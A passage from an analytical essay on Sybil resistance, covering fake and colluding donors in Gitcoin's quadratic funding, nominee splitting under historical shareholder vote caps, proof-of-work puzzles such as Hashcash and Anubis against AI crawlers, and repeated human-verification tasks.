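The formula is meant to solve the free-rider problem. Suppose 100 people would each gain 5 cents from an extra dollar a town spends on a park. The dollar is worth $5 to them together, but none of them would give a dollar to get 5 cents back. Under quadratic funding, if all 100 have given the same amount, an extra cent from any one of them adds about a dollar to the park's budget. That dollar is worth 5 cents to the donor, so the extra cent is worth giving. Donations rise until another dollar for the park is worth one dollar to all the donors combined, which is the efficient level.

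A single gift of $100 earns no match, because the square of its square root is $100. The same $100 given as 100 gifts of $1 produces a total of 100² = $10,000, and so a match of $9,900. The match can also be calculated by adding $2 for every pair of donors who give $1 each. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 donors, whether they are 100 people or one person with 100 identities.

The proof that quadratic funding is efficient assumes that "we can verifiably distinguish among and identify these citizens." It also assumes that citizens act separately and care only about their own benefit.

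### False donors and colluding donors

Buterin and colleagues distinguish fraud, in which one person poses as many, from collusion, in which real people coordinate at the expense of others. Their example of fraud uses a version of quadratic funding for limited budgets, which weights the quadratic formula at 10% and ordinary unmatched donations at 90%. One person poses as 20 donors who each give $1 to a project that person owns. The quadratic part pays 0.1 × 20² = $40, twice the $20 the fraudster put in.

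They conclude that fraud becomes profitable above ten identities, or one divided by the weight. But this calculation omits the part of the formula that passes on unmatched donations. With twenty identities giving $1 each, that part adds $18, bringing the project's total to $58. Even two identities giving $1 each make a profit of 20 cents. A low weight reduces the profit from fraud but doesn't set a safe number of identities.

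Real donors who collude can gain by cheating one another, a problem that one person with 100 accounts doesn't face. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a project that returns the money to them. Under the same 10% weight, the quadratic part pays $1 million, or $10,000 each. A member who secretly gives nothing reduces everyone's payment to $9,801 but saves $1,000, and comes out $801 ahead. Every member has this incentive, so the group may fall apart. However, identity checks can stop the single fraudster but not 100 real people, and a project that bribes donors can require proof of each donation before paying. For fraud, Buterin and colleagues propose identity verification, audits of small groups that receive large matches, and heavy penalties. They consider collusion the harder problem, because quadratic funding is meant to encourage communities to form but works only if donors don't coordinate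 too well.

### Gitcoin's rounds

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, became the main testing ground for quadratic funding. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes how its rounds work. Gitcoin vets the projects, collects donations for a set period and calculates each project's match. It then scales the matches to fit a fixed pool, usually $50,000 to $200,000.

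Because matches are scaled to fit a fixed pool, an attacker takes money from other projects rather than increasing the amount the sponsor pays. Suppose a pool of $10,000 has one honest project with 100 real donors of $1 each. A second project gets no match if an attacker gives it $100 under one name, but it gets $5,000 if the attacker splits the $100 evenly across 100 names. If there is no minimum donation, the attacker can use 1,000 names giving 10 cents each and take about $9,100.

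Gitcoin's 24th round of grants, in October 2025, had several defenses against Sybil attacks. Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) covers the two quadratic funding rounds that the donation platform ran for Gitcoin, with matching pools of $200,000 and $100,000. A donation counted toward the match only if it was worth more than $1 and the donor had a high enough score from Passport, a service that rates the evidence that a unique person controls an address. No project could receive more than 5% of the larger pool or 15% of the smaller one.

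Attackers had a lot to gain by getting past these checks, because the pools in the October round held about $8 for every dollar donated. Donors gave $36,657 in that round, down from $95,278 in the previous one, in April 2025 (Gitcoin, 2026).

Giveth also looked for Sybil donors who had passed the checks, and found that removing them had "no practical influence on the results." It attributed this to its matching formula, which gives less weight to donors who give in similar ways. But Giveth didn't publish how many donors it suspected, so the result could also mean that there were few of them or that the review missed most of them.

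The checks also affected projects that said they had raised their money honestly. A cofounder of Recon, a software project, complained that the project ranked fifth by donations and 13th by number of donors, but only 28th by matching funds. Giveth replied that only nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, were eligible for matching, and that four of those came from people who had given to no other project.

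### Discounting donors who give alike

Giveth used a formula called connection-oriented quadratic funding, or CO-QF. Miller and colleagues developed it because ordinary quadratic funding overpays groups whose members care about one another. Someone who donates partly for a friend's benefit gives more than the theory predicts, and the ordinary formula multiplies the excess. Miller and colleagues note that a Sybil identity can be seen as an extreme case, a donor who cares a great deal about its creator.

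CO-QF replaces pairs of donors with pairs of groups. Gitcoin had little information about its donors' social ties, so it treated the donors to each project as a group. To find a project's match, a program takes every pair of groups and adds up the project's donations from people who belong only to the first group, then does the same for the second. It multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. Each donation counts in proportion to the share of the donor's money that went to the group's project.

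Suppose Ann gives $1 to a text editor and $1 to a mapping program, while Ben gives $1 to the text editor and $1 to a game. Ordinary quadratic funding gives the editor a match of $2 before scaling. CO-QF gives it $1, because Ann's and Ben's donations each count half. If Ben had given to the mapping program instead of the game, the editor would have received no match. A donor who gives only to the editor also adds nothing to its match, so a hundred Sybils who give only to one project earn it no match by themselves.

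An attacker can respond by having the Sybils donate to other projects as well. An earlier version of the scheme grouped donors together only if they had supported exactly the same set of projects, so Sybils could look unrelated by adding tiny donations to different combinations of other projects. Ten other projects allow 1,024 combinations. Miller and colleagues discarded this version because an attack could do about as much damage as under ordinary quadratic funding.

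The later formula makes the disguise expensive, because a tiny donation to another project gives the donor only a tiny weight in that project's group. The attacker does best by giving half the money to other projects. In a round with 48 projects, like the larger of the two that Giveth ran, $100 of Sybil donations can then produce a match of at most $1,150 before scaling, from those donations alone. The match reaches that maximum at 47 identities. Under ordinary quadratic funding, the same $100 split among 100 identities produces a match of $9,900, and the match keeps growing as identities are added. These figures overstate the difference between the formulas, though, because CO-QF also reduces honest projects' matches before scaling.

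This protection also disadvantages honest donors with similar tastes. One of the eight volunteer round managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed complained that people who independently reach the same conclusion about which projects are good "start getting penalized." All eight still thought CO-QF distributed money better than the old formula, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since a new donor no longer always increased a project's match.

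Between late 2023 and the 2025 paper, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 rounds used CO-QF or a blend of the two formulas, and those rounds gave out about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. This shows that organizers liked CO-QF, but is little help in judging how many Sybils it stopped. The researchers simulated donors who care about one another, with a single project and no false identities. The researchers also had a stake in the work, since Weyl helped invent quadratic funding and one of the three worked part-time for Gitcoin during the design.

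### Gitcoin in 2026

Gitcoin decided to end its grants program in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Gitcoin DAO*, a budget report by its chief of staff (MathildaDV, 2026). In July, Gitcoin announced that it would build an app to help people find local businesses and events. It still had a matching pool of about $10.2 million and planned to keep using quadratic funding for projects outside blockchain, starting with a round in October.

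Gitcoin's own explanations for the change concern money and demand, not Sybil attacks. In *where does legitimacy come from?*, an August 2026 post, its founder wrote that Gitcoin's market had "almost completely evaporated" between 2024 and 2026. By the founder's count, Gitcoin had distributed $69 million to about 4,000 projects. *Transition Stewards Meetings*, notes from the advisers overseeing the change, cites overexpansion and weak demand for public-goods funding. As of their fourth meeting, the advisers had not decided whether Gitcoin should continue separately, move to another organization or close.

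## Voting caps in early companies and their evasion through nominees

Shareholders evaded voting limits long before online accounts existed. Many early companies capped the number of votes one person could cast, regardless of how many shares they owned. Companies identified voters by the names on their share registers, so each name was an identity and the investor behind it was the entity. An investor with more shares than the cap let them vote could put some in friends' names and tell the friends how to vote.

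### Why companies limited large shareholders

A company could give one vote to each shareholder or one vote to each share. *The Government of Business Corporations* (Ratner, 1970) describes how two factions competing for control of the Virginia Company between 1618 and 1625 argued over which rule to use, because the choice could change who won.

One vote per share left small shareholders exposed to large ones. In the Mineral and Battery Works, an English company chartered in 1568, one investor acquired between a fifth and a quarter of the shares. By 1574, he or she had allegedly used those votes and fraudulent accounts to lower the rent that three shareholders paid to the company.

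Many companies compromised by tying votes to stock but capping the number each shareholder could cast. In the late seventeenth century, the Greenland company gave one vote for £500 of stock and a maximum of two votes for £1,000. The Bank of England required £500 of stock for a vote and allowed nobody more than one. During the eighteenth century, almost all English business companies set a fairly low maximum. In the United States, where states chartered more than 300 business corporations between the Revolution and 1801, limits of ten or twenty votes were common.

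Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, defended a compromise of this kind in a 1790 report proposing a national bank. Hamilton thought one vote per share would make it too easy for a few large shareholders to combine and "monopolize the power and benefits of the bank." But he thought one vote per person would give large shareholders less weight than was reasonable, and perhaps less than the bank's own security required. The charter that Congress passed in 1791 gave one vote for one share and 20 votes for 100 shares, according to *The First and Second Banks of the United States* (Holdsworth and Dewey, 1910). A holder of 100 shares therefore had a fifth of a vote per share.

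Scholars disagree about the purpose of these limits. *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* (2024) notes that most research has focused on how companies moved from restricted voting to one vote per share. The historian Colleen Dunlavy links the early limits to a democratic idea of membership, in which shareholders resembled citizens. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler argue that the limits protected shareholders who were also customers.

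Suppose a farmer owns 1% of a turnpike company and pays $20 a year in tolls. If the company doubles its tolls and earns another $1,000, the farmer pays $20 more and receives $10 more in profits. An investor who owns 40% and never uses the road gains $400. The farmer has good reason to want a limit on that investor's votes.

The laws Ratner collected give some support to the second account. New York's 1807 turnpike law allowed one vote per share for the first ten shares and one vote for every five shares after that, but its 1811 manufacturing law gave every share a vote. Travelers on a turnpike often had no other good road, while manufacturers' customers could buy elsewhere. Massachusetts similarly limited votes in banks, insurers and railroads but not in manufacturing companies.

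However, an 1836 North Carolina law also reduced the votes of large shareholders in silk and sugar companies, where the need to protect customers is less obvious. Ratner attributes the American limits partly to a widespread fear that corporations and the people who controlled them would weaken democratic government. This is closer to Dunlavy's view. But Ratner found no real evidence that the common law ever required one vote per member in a business corporation, so any democratic idea behind the limits had to take effect through individual charters and statutes.

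### Splitting in the East India Company

The East India Company's shareholders met in a General Court, which Bowen (1991) describes in *The 'Little Parliament'* as the company's ultimate sovereign body. Before 1773, anyone who held at least £500 of stock could vote there.

Accounts differ on whether a larger holding gave more votes, probably because there were two East India companies. Ratner mentions a sliding scale of votes in the charter the old company received in 1698. That company merged with a newer rival between 1702 and 1709. According to Bowen, votes in the merged company began to increase with the size of a holding only after 1773, so before then a shareholder with £10,000 of stock had the same single vote as one with £500.

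Parliament had once considered limiting ownership instead. *The Government of India* reports that the House of Commons passed resolutions to restrict how much stock one person could hold in the old company, which Sir Josiah Child and a few supporters then controlled. The Commons dropped the resulting bill after Child refused the terms.

Under the East India Company's rule of one vote per holder, £10,000 of stock could produce 20 votes instead of one if it was divided among 20 names. In the 1760s, rival parties led by Robert Clive, the general who had won Bengal for the company, and Laurence Sulivan, a leading director, divided stock among friends to win votes, a practice people at the time called "splitting."

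In his 1840 essay on Clive, Macaulay wrote that Clive himself spent £100,000 on stock for this purpose. That would have provided 200 votes if £100,000 was the face value of the stock, or 125 if it was the purchase price and the stock sold at 160% of face value. Either number would have mattered in a company that had 2,826 stock accounts in March 1773, not all of them large enough to vote. But Bowen calls the essay's picture of the General Court "somewhat impressionistic," so £100,000 is better treated as a rough figure.

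Clive would not have lost this money, because friends could return the stock after the vote. An extra vote mainly meant tying up £500 for a while, with the risk that the price would fall or that a friend would keep the stock. A shareholder who already owned a large amount of stock did not have to raise more money.

### The Acts of 1767 and 1773

Parliament first tried to slow splitting with an Act of 1767, which required people to hold their stock for six months before they could vote. The parties could get around this by dividing the stock earlier. For an April election, they had to finish by October.

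The Regulating Act of 1773 went much further:

- It raised the minimum holding for a vote from £500 to £1,000.
- It extended the waiting period from six months to twelve.
- Voters had to swear that the stock belonged to them and that they did not hold it in trust for anyone else.
- Any side agreement to return the stock was void, so a nominee could legally keep it.
- A nominee who returned the stock anyway would forfeit £1,000.

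The first two changes raised the cost of an extra vote for anyone who had to borrow. At 5% interest, borrowing £500 for six months costs £12.50 and borrowing £1,000 for a year costs £50, before subtracting any dividends. The changes did little to deter an investor who had owned the stock for years and could leave it in friends' names indefinitely.

The other measures made it harder to trust a nominee. Someone who had lent £1,000 of stock to a stranger could no longer go to court to get it back, and the stranger had a financial reason to keep it. But a brother or a loyal political ally might return it anyway, and the forfeit mattered only if someone could prove the arrangement. The oath also did not cover people who really owned their stock but voted as a patron wished.

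The Act also gave large shareholders more votes in their own names: two for £3,000, three for £6,000 and four for £10,000. This brought the rule closer to a proportional one, under which splitting gains nothing:

| Stock | Before 1773: one name | Before 1773: split into £500 holdings | After 1773: one name | After 1773: split into £1,000 holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 1 vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | 1 vote |
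| £3,000 | 1 vote | 6 votes | 2 votes | 3 votes |
| £6,000 | 1 vote | 12 votes | 3 votes | 6 votes |
| £10,000 | 1 vote | 20 votes | 4 votes | 10 votes |

An investor with £10,000 of stock could previously gain 19 votes by splitting the holding and could now gain only six. But honest shareholders with between £500 and £1,000 of stock lost their votes.

The Act clearly made splitting more expensive and less rewarding, but there is little direct evidence of how many people still did it. A nominee who swore a false oath and later returned the stock left the same entries in the register as an honest buyer who later sold. A fall in the number of voters would not prove that splitting had declined either, since the higher minimum would have reduced the number anyway.

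### The Second Bank of the United States

Congress chartered a second national bank in 1816, again with a scale of votes. One or two shares gave one vote, 100 shares gave 20, and 200 shares gave 30, the maximum for any shareholder. The evidence of shareholders splitting holdings is much more specific for this bank than for the East India Company, because a congressional committee investigated the bank and reported in January 1819.

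George Williams of Baltimore owned 1,172 shares but had subscribed for them in 1,172 different names, acting as the supposed owners' attorney. In one name, the shares would have given Williams 30 votes, but in 1,172 names they could give 1,172. One share per name produced the most votes, because a second share in the same name added none. Williams was well below the charter's separate limit of 3,000 shares per subscriber.

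Other investors did the same on a smaller scale, dividing their shares into parcels of one to 20. As a result, Baltimore had about a seventh of the shares but a quarter of the votes, while Philadelphia had nearly a third of the shares but only two ninths of the votes. On average, a share in Baltimore carried about 2.6 times as many votes as a share in Philadelphia.

The scale favored small shareholders, so the difference could have been innocent if Baltimore had many of them. But the committee found that 15 people controlled three quarters of the city's stock. Under their own names, they could have cast no more than 450 votes between them.

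The Second Bank's number of recorded shareholders fell from 31,349 in 1817 to 2,720 in 1820. Dewey, who wrote the book's section on the bank, took the earlier figure as evidence of speculation. The drop doesn't show how many names were false, because genuine small investors may also have sold their shares.

The bank itself made it cheaper to hold shares. Subscribers paid in installments, and the directors did not insist on prompt payment. In December 1816 they also agreed to lend shareholders money for the second installment, with the shares as security. By early 1818, the bank had lent more than $11 million against its own stock. A speculator could therefore control many shares and their votes with fairly little money.

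Dewey concluded that speculators controlled the bank from the start. When borrowers in Baltimore and elsewhere later failed to repay, the bank took back 37,954 shares and reduced its capital by nearly $3.8 million. False names had helped the speculators gain control, but reckless lending and weak supervision of the branches also contributed to the losses.

The charter did not clearly define the powers of the officials who ran the elections, and they had no way to stop the abuse. The U.S. House's *A Bill to Enforce Those Provisions of the Act Entitled An Act...* dealt with the right to vote for the bank's directors. Dewey probably overstates the case in writing that Congress later made it impossible for shareholders to cast more votes than they were entitled to, since officials would still have had to find out who owned the shares.

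One attorney could act for all 1,172 people, so Williams did not need them to attend a meeting. States tried to make it harder to collect votes this way. A law in the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1819* required anyone who voted on another person's behalf in a bank election to have a written authorization, signed before a witness, endorsed with an oath and filed at the bank. An election official who accepted such a vote without this authorization committed a misdemeanor.

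Massachusetts later barred anyone from voting more than 50 shares in a manufacturing company on behalf of others, unless one person owned them all. An investor who had spread 1,000 shares over many names would have needed at least 20 people to cast the votes. The limit made a large number of nominees harder to manage and more likely to attract attention, though it didn't reveal who owned the shares.

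### *Pender v. Lushington*

In *Pender v. Lushington* (1877), an English judge had to decide whether the Direct United States Cable Company could reject nominees' votes. The company gave shareholders who had held their shares for three months one vote for every ten shares, up to a maximum of 100 votes. An owner of 5,000 shares could cast 100 votes under one name, or 500 by splitting the shares equally among five names. Shareholders needed far fewer nominees to evade this cap than in the Second Bank, because every ten shares carried a full vote until the holder reached the limit.

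At a general meeting, the chairman rejected the votes of some registered shareholders because they held their shares as trustees for people who each owned more than 1,000 shares in total. With those votes included, a majority had supported the resolutions. Pender, one of the shareholders, sued to have the rejected votes counted, and Sir George Jessel ruled in his favor.

The other side argued that the votes had an improper purpose and might ruin the company. Jessel considered this irrelevant because the right to vote was part of the property in a share, and owners could use their property for any reason. He compared the case to a landlord with six tenants who all owed rent. If the landlord seized the goods of only the three who had voted for a parliamentary candidate he opposed, a court could not intervene, because those three still owed the money.

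The outcome depended on the meaning of "member" in the company's rules, which limited each member's votes. Jessel decided that "member" meant a person on the register. The company sent meeting notices to registered shareholders, and the vote counters had no other list to check votes against.

The Companies Act of 1862 also prohibited English companies from entering any notice of a trust on the register, and under this company's rules, notice of a trust did not affect it. Jessel concluded that the chairman had no right even to ask who really owned the shares. He ordered the directors to respect the resolutions until the court decided otherwise, and added that Pender had a personal right to have his vote recorded, whether or not he was in the majority.

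A share register that doesn't record trusts can't enforce a cap on owners. To apply the cap, an official has to add up all the shares that belong to one person, and only the trusts connect those shares. If five nominees each hold 1,000 shares for the same owner, the register shows five members exactly at the limit. The nominees are real people, so checking that each one exists would not help. The same check fails against people who rent out their digital credentials.

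Keeping trusts off the register meant that a company did not have to settle disputes between trustees and the people they held shares for before it could count a vote or pay a dividend. But the rule also made nominees safer for owners to use, because a court would still enforce the trust between them and stop the nominee from keeping the shares. The 1773 Act, by contrast, had required voters to deny that there was a trust and made any agreement to give the stock back unenforceable.

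Jessel was interpreting one company's rules. Another company might have written its limit to cover everyone with an interest in the shares, but it would still have had to rely mostly on what shareholders chose to disclose.

### Why the caps disappeared

By the end of the nineteenth century, few laws still restricted the votes of large shareholders. These are some of the limits whose history Ratner traced:

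| Law | Limit | End of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1849 | One third of all votes per shareholder | 1874 |
| New York turnpikes, 1807 | One vote per share up to ten, then one for every five | Apparently 1890 |
| Massachusetts railroads | No votes for shares beyond a tenth of the total | Apparently 1906 |
| England, suggested rules of 1862 | One vote per share up to ten, one for every five up to 100, then one for every ten | 1908 (1906 according to Dunlavy) |
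| Massachusetts banks | Ten votes | 1910 |
| Massachusetts insurers | Thirty votes | 1928 |

Ratner attributes the early relaxation of American voting limits to politics within the companies. The companies asked legislatures for the change, probably under pressure from people who held many shares or wanted to. This explanation does not involve nominees. If large shareholders could have avoided the limits easily and safely, they would have had little reason to seek their removal. The requests therefore suggest that the limits still restricted at least some of them.

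The timing also makes evasion an unlikely main cause. After the committee exposed Williams, Congress tried to enforce the Second Bank's limit instead of abolishing it. England kept its suggested scale for about 30 years after *Pender v. Lushington*, even though the scale let a holder of 1,000 shares go from 118 votes to 1,000 by splitting the shares evenly among a hundred names.

Massachusetts kept its voting limits on banks and insurers into the twentieth century but never had a similar limit for manufacturers. If evasion had been the main reason limits disappeared, this difference would suggest that nominees were harder to find for a bank than for a factory, and there is no obvious reason why they would be. Hansmann and Pargendler's account explains the difference better, because a bank's or an insurer's shareholders were more likely than a manufacturer's to be its customers.

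Evasion may still have weakened support for the limits. A cap that a rival could avoid with five nominees gave a small shareholder little protection, and investors who refused to use nominees had fewer votes than those who used them. This would have helped large shareholders argue for one vote per share, but the surviving evidence points more strongly to their influence than to failed enforcement.

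## Proof of work and repeated human tasks

A system that uses proof of work requires evidence that a computer has performed computation, and it can check that evidence itself. It therefore doesn't have to rely on accurate names, as a share register does, or on phone companies, as a website that asks for phone numbers does.

### How a hash puzzle works

Anubis, a program that protects websites from automated visitors, uses a puzzle much like the one in Douceur's computation test:

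1. The website sends the visitor's computer a random string, called the challenge.
2. The computer adds a number to the end of the string and hashes the result. It tries one number after another until the hash begins with enough zeros.
3. The computer sends back the number that worked, and the website hashes the string once to check it.

Nobody can predict a hash without calculating it, so the search has no known shortcut. Anubis writes hashes in base 16, so each digit has a one in 16 chance of being zero. Finding four zeros takes 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average, and finding five takes about a million.

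Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 that email senders do a computation to show that they think the message is worth receiving. According to *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004), this scheme needed a central authority with a secret key. Adam Back independently invented Hashcash, which needed no such authority. The sender hashes a string that includes the recipient's address and the time, so a solution works for only one recipient, who can reject it if it is old or has already been used.

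Hashcash requires computational work for each message, so sending a thousand messages takes the same work from one address as from a thousand. An attacker therefore gains nothing by splitting messages across addresses.

Bitcoin uses a much harder puzzle to decide who adds the next block. In the version Chen and colleagues describe, each attempt includes the miner's public key and data from the current blockchain, so other miners can't claim the solution and nobody can prepare solutions far in advance. The protocol sets the difficulty so that miners together find a solution in a chosen average time, such as ten minutes.

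Every attempt has the same chance of success whichever key the miner uses, so the number of identities no longer matters. However, a few large miners can still gain most of the influence.

### Paying once or paying continually

A system can also require users to solve a puzzle once for each identity they create. An attacker can keep each identity, so a single computer can collect identities for a year and use them all in the same poll.

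A Bitcoin miner who stops computing cannot add the next block, regardless of past work. An attacker therefore has to keep spending on computation for as long as the attack lasts. The drawback is that honest miners have to keep spending too, even when nobody is attacking.

### Why puzzles did not stop spam

Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard an email puzzle would have to be to keep spammers from making a profit. They estimated that a computer for sending spam cost at most $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection. If spammers charged 0.005 cents per message, they had to send 20,000 messages a day from each computer to break even. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would limit each computer to that number.

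But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per message, and advertisers of mortgages or fake medicines could probably afford to pay that again. At that price, a spammer would need to send only 2,000 messages a day from each computer to make a daily profit of $1 per computer. The puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds to keep spammers below that number.

Spammers could also use other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million infected machines, a plausible number given the virus outbreaks of the time. Reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each message would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve.

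An average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists. At 346 seconds each, these would take nearly six hours of computation. The limit of 250 messages a day is only about four times this average. The limit of 2,000 is 33 times the average, but spammers would buy fast computers. Even with the best puzzle design then available, the fastest machines were four times as fast as the slowest, which reduces that margin to about eight times.

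Laurie and Clayton examined one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. They found that 1.56% of customers sent more than four times the average number of emails and 0.62% sent more than eight times the average. Spammers' machines run all day, but many people turn on their computers shortly before sending email. Limits of four and eight times the average, spread evenly over 24 hours, would therefore have inconvenienced more legitimate senders, 13% and 5% respectively.

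Back objected that the calculation ignored schemes that require work only for a first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that such schemes might change the result but would "introduce lots of complications." Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring work only for messages that look like spam. Both ideas would spare most honest senders the work, but the recipient would need another way to recognize acquaintances or spam. Laurie and Clayton's estimates of spam prices were rough, but their argument against requiring the same work from everyone doesn't depend on the exact figures. It would fail only if attackers needed to do thousands of times as much as honest users, and Laurie and Clayton found that they needed to do only four to eight times as much.

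### Anubis and AI crawlers

Website owners returned to hash puzzles in 2025 to deter crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Xe Iaso released Anubis, a tool that sets such puzzles, that January after Amazon's crawler overloaded Iaso's code server. The software projects GNOME, FFmpeg and Wine adopted it, as did UNESCO and the archives of the Linux kernel mailing list.

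In *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, Iaso explains that Anubis follows the basic idea of Hashcash. But a visitor who solves the puzzle gets a token that the browser presents with every later request. The token lasts a week by default, so the visitor doesn't have to solve a new puzzle for each page.

Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, gives rough solving times for an efficient program and for the JavaScript code that an ordinary browser runs. The last row extends the estimates at the same speeds:

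| Zeros required | Average attempts | Efficient program | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (common default) | 65,536 | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 20 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 0.3 seconds | 34 seconds |

A person waits longer than these times because the browser also has to load and reload the page. Zakaria puts the whole delay at 1 to 5 seconds with four zeros and 5 to 15 seconds with five. Phones and old computers take longer, and people whose browsers don't run JavaScript can't get in.

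A crawler needs very little computation to solve the puzzles. In *Anubis* (2025), Ormandy used the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a proxy for the number of websites using it. A small, free Google virtual machine could solve about 32 puzzles a second, enough to get a week's access to every site in six minutes. At that rate, a crawler with a million network addresses could get a separate token for each in less than nine hours, so limiting the number of pages per token would not help much.

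Codeberg, which hosts software projects, reported in August 2025 that many AI crawlers had learned to solve Anubis's puzzles, although it praised Anubis for having worked for months. According to It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power*, administrators of Kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's code, had blocked network addresses and then whole networks, until the crawlers switched to millions of home and mobile addresses. Anubis then worked for a while, but the crawlers began solving harder and harder puzzles.

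Ryabitsev-Prime, who helps run the site, found that bots were solving puzzles with five zeros and that requiring six made the site usable only to "extremely patient people." Ryabitsev-Prime wrote that Anubis and a filter for unlikely requests together removed about 45% of requests during one surge of about 40,000 a minute. The site still uses between 14 and 16 of its 90 processor cores solely to prepare pages for crawlers.

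Anubis's puzzles always took little computation to solve, so it probably worked at first because most crawlers weren't programmed to solve them. It may still stop simple crawlers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) notes that Anubis's documentation recommends combining proof of work with stronger methods such as fingerprinting, which identifies a visitor's software by its technical traits.

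In September 2026, Iaso's *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* announced an optional puzzle that also requires a lot of memory. Memory speed varies less between computers than processor speed, so the new puzzle should reduce the crawlers' advantage, but crawlers can still reuse a token for a week. Borisov's *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* reports that Kernel.org is instead considering offering fewer pages to crawl and limiting the most demanding operations for anonymous visitors, which would reduce the load however many identities a crawler has.

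### Charging more during an attack

Anubis's default puzzle is equally hard whether one newcomer arrives or a million. Diksha Gupta, Jared Saia and Maxwell Young instead designed defenses in which, as Maleki and colleagues summarize them, honest participants use asymptotically less of a resource than the attacker during a significant attack, so their use shrinks relative to the attacker's as the attacker uses more. They call the approach resource burning because participants use up the resource and have to supply more to continue.

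Such a gap can arise when each newcomer must do more computation than the last. Suppose the first newcomer in an hour must do one second of computation, the second must do two seconds, and so on. An attacker who adds 100 identities in an hour must do 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 seconds of computation, and an honest person who arrives next must do 101. If the attacker adds 1,000 identities instead, the attacker's computation rises about a hundredfold, to 500,500 seconds, and the honest person's rises about tenfold, to 1,001.

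Increasing the work required to join doesn't stop a patient attacker, who can add one identity an hour when the least work is required and keep them all. The system therefore also has to make members solve new puzzles periodically, with everyone doing so at the same time, as Douceur's proof requires. It removes members who miss the deadline.

These rules protect honest participants only if the attacker has a limited share of the total computing power. Otherwise, all its identities could pass the simultaneous test. Messages must also arrive on time, participants must agree on how many newcomers have joined recently, and honest newcomers must arrive at a fairly steady rate. If 1,000 honest people joined in the same hour after a news story, they would need 500,500 seconds of computation in total, even without an attack. An attacker willing to lose money could still keep people out, because after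 1,000 joins the next newcomer would have to compute for 1,001 seconds, or almost 17 minutes.

### CAPTCHAs and paid solvers

Computers differ in speed far more than people do. A CAPTCHA gives a visitor a task that is easy for humans, such as picking out certain images. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes these tasks as difficult for "contemporary programs," so they need replacing as programs improve.

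Attackers who don't have a program that can solve CAPTCHAs can use CAPTCHA farms, which pay workers low wages to solve them for bots. In the market for Google accounts in 2013 and 2014, an attacker could get an email account and a solved CAPTCHA for 0.57 cents in total. If a system requires a CAPTCHA only at registration, the attacker can use the account afterward without solving another.

*NGCaptcha* (2025) combines optical-illusion images with a hash puzzle that takes a browser one or two seconds. The paper estimates that 100,000 challenges would take several days of computing, which is roughly right for a single browser. But if an efficient program is a hundred times as fast, as in Zakaria's estimates for Anubis, it would solve the hash puzzles in about half an hour, and the protection would depend almost entirely on the images.

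### The Human Challenge Oracle

*Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, January 2026) proposes giving people such tasks repeatedly. The system divides time into periods, and each identity must complete at least one task per period to stay active. It creates each task for one identity and one period, and rejects any answer that misses the deadline, which was 5 to 30 seconds in the paper's tests. An attacker therefore can't save answers for later or use one answer for several identities.

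If one person can complete at most *k* tasks per period and AI can't do them, an attacker with *m* people can keep at most *m* × *k* identities active. Hired workers count toward *m*, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of identities and recurs every period.

The cost per identity may still be tiny, because *k* can be large. If a task takes ten seconds and the period is an hour, one person can maintain 360 identities. A worker paid $2 an hour would cost about half a cent per identity per hour. With one task a day, the same worker could maintain 2,880 identities in an eight-hour shift. Shorter periods lower this number but require honest users to complete more tasks. With a period of one minute, a worker could maintain only six identities, but an honest user would have to complete 1,440 tasks a day.

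Maleki and colleagues tested the idea with 30 people, who each did 20 tasks of every type, and several publicly available AI models that can interpret images. They ran 100 trials per model for each type of task:

| Task | Human success | AI success | Average human time | Average AI time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching distorted images | 92% | 12% | 6.2 seconds | 18.4 seconds |
| Short reasoning problems | 85% | 18% | 11.8 seconds | 22.1 seconds |
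| Reading a phrase aloud or moving on request | 100% | About 0% | 8.1 seconds | Not reported |
| Following or selecting moving targets | 95% | About 0% | 14.5 seconds | Not reported |

These results are weak evidence that the tasks are hard for AI. Maleki and colleagues don't name the models, and they tested each through its standard interface without adapting it to the tasks. Slow responses alone caused a significant share of the failures, so a faster model might have passed more often without being better at the tasks. The models scored near zero on reading aloud, but an attacker who connected a speech generator might do much better. Following a moving target may need only a simple program that locates it on the screen.

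AI models have also improved considerably since then. The consumer agent that Cequence observed on a telecom carrier's site could already sign in and shop for phones through a browser. Maleki and colleagues call their results illustrative and acknowledge that they did not test attackers with specialized software or teams of people and AI.

Even a low AI success rate undermines the limit of *m* × *k* identities. The proof treats AI's contribution as negligible, but at a 12% success rate, an attacker with 10,000 free identities could keep about 1,200 active in each period without hiring anyone. Allowing retries makes this worse, because ten attempts would give the same solver a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Without retries, an honest user who succeeds 92% of the time and has one task a day would lose access on about 29 days a year.

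Maleki and colleagues propose switching to other types of task when AI learns to do the current ones. Their guarantee requires at least one suitable type in every period. Each replacement must be a task that AI can't do in a few seconds but almost all people can, including those with visual, hearing or motor impairments.

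## Proof of stake and caps on stake pools

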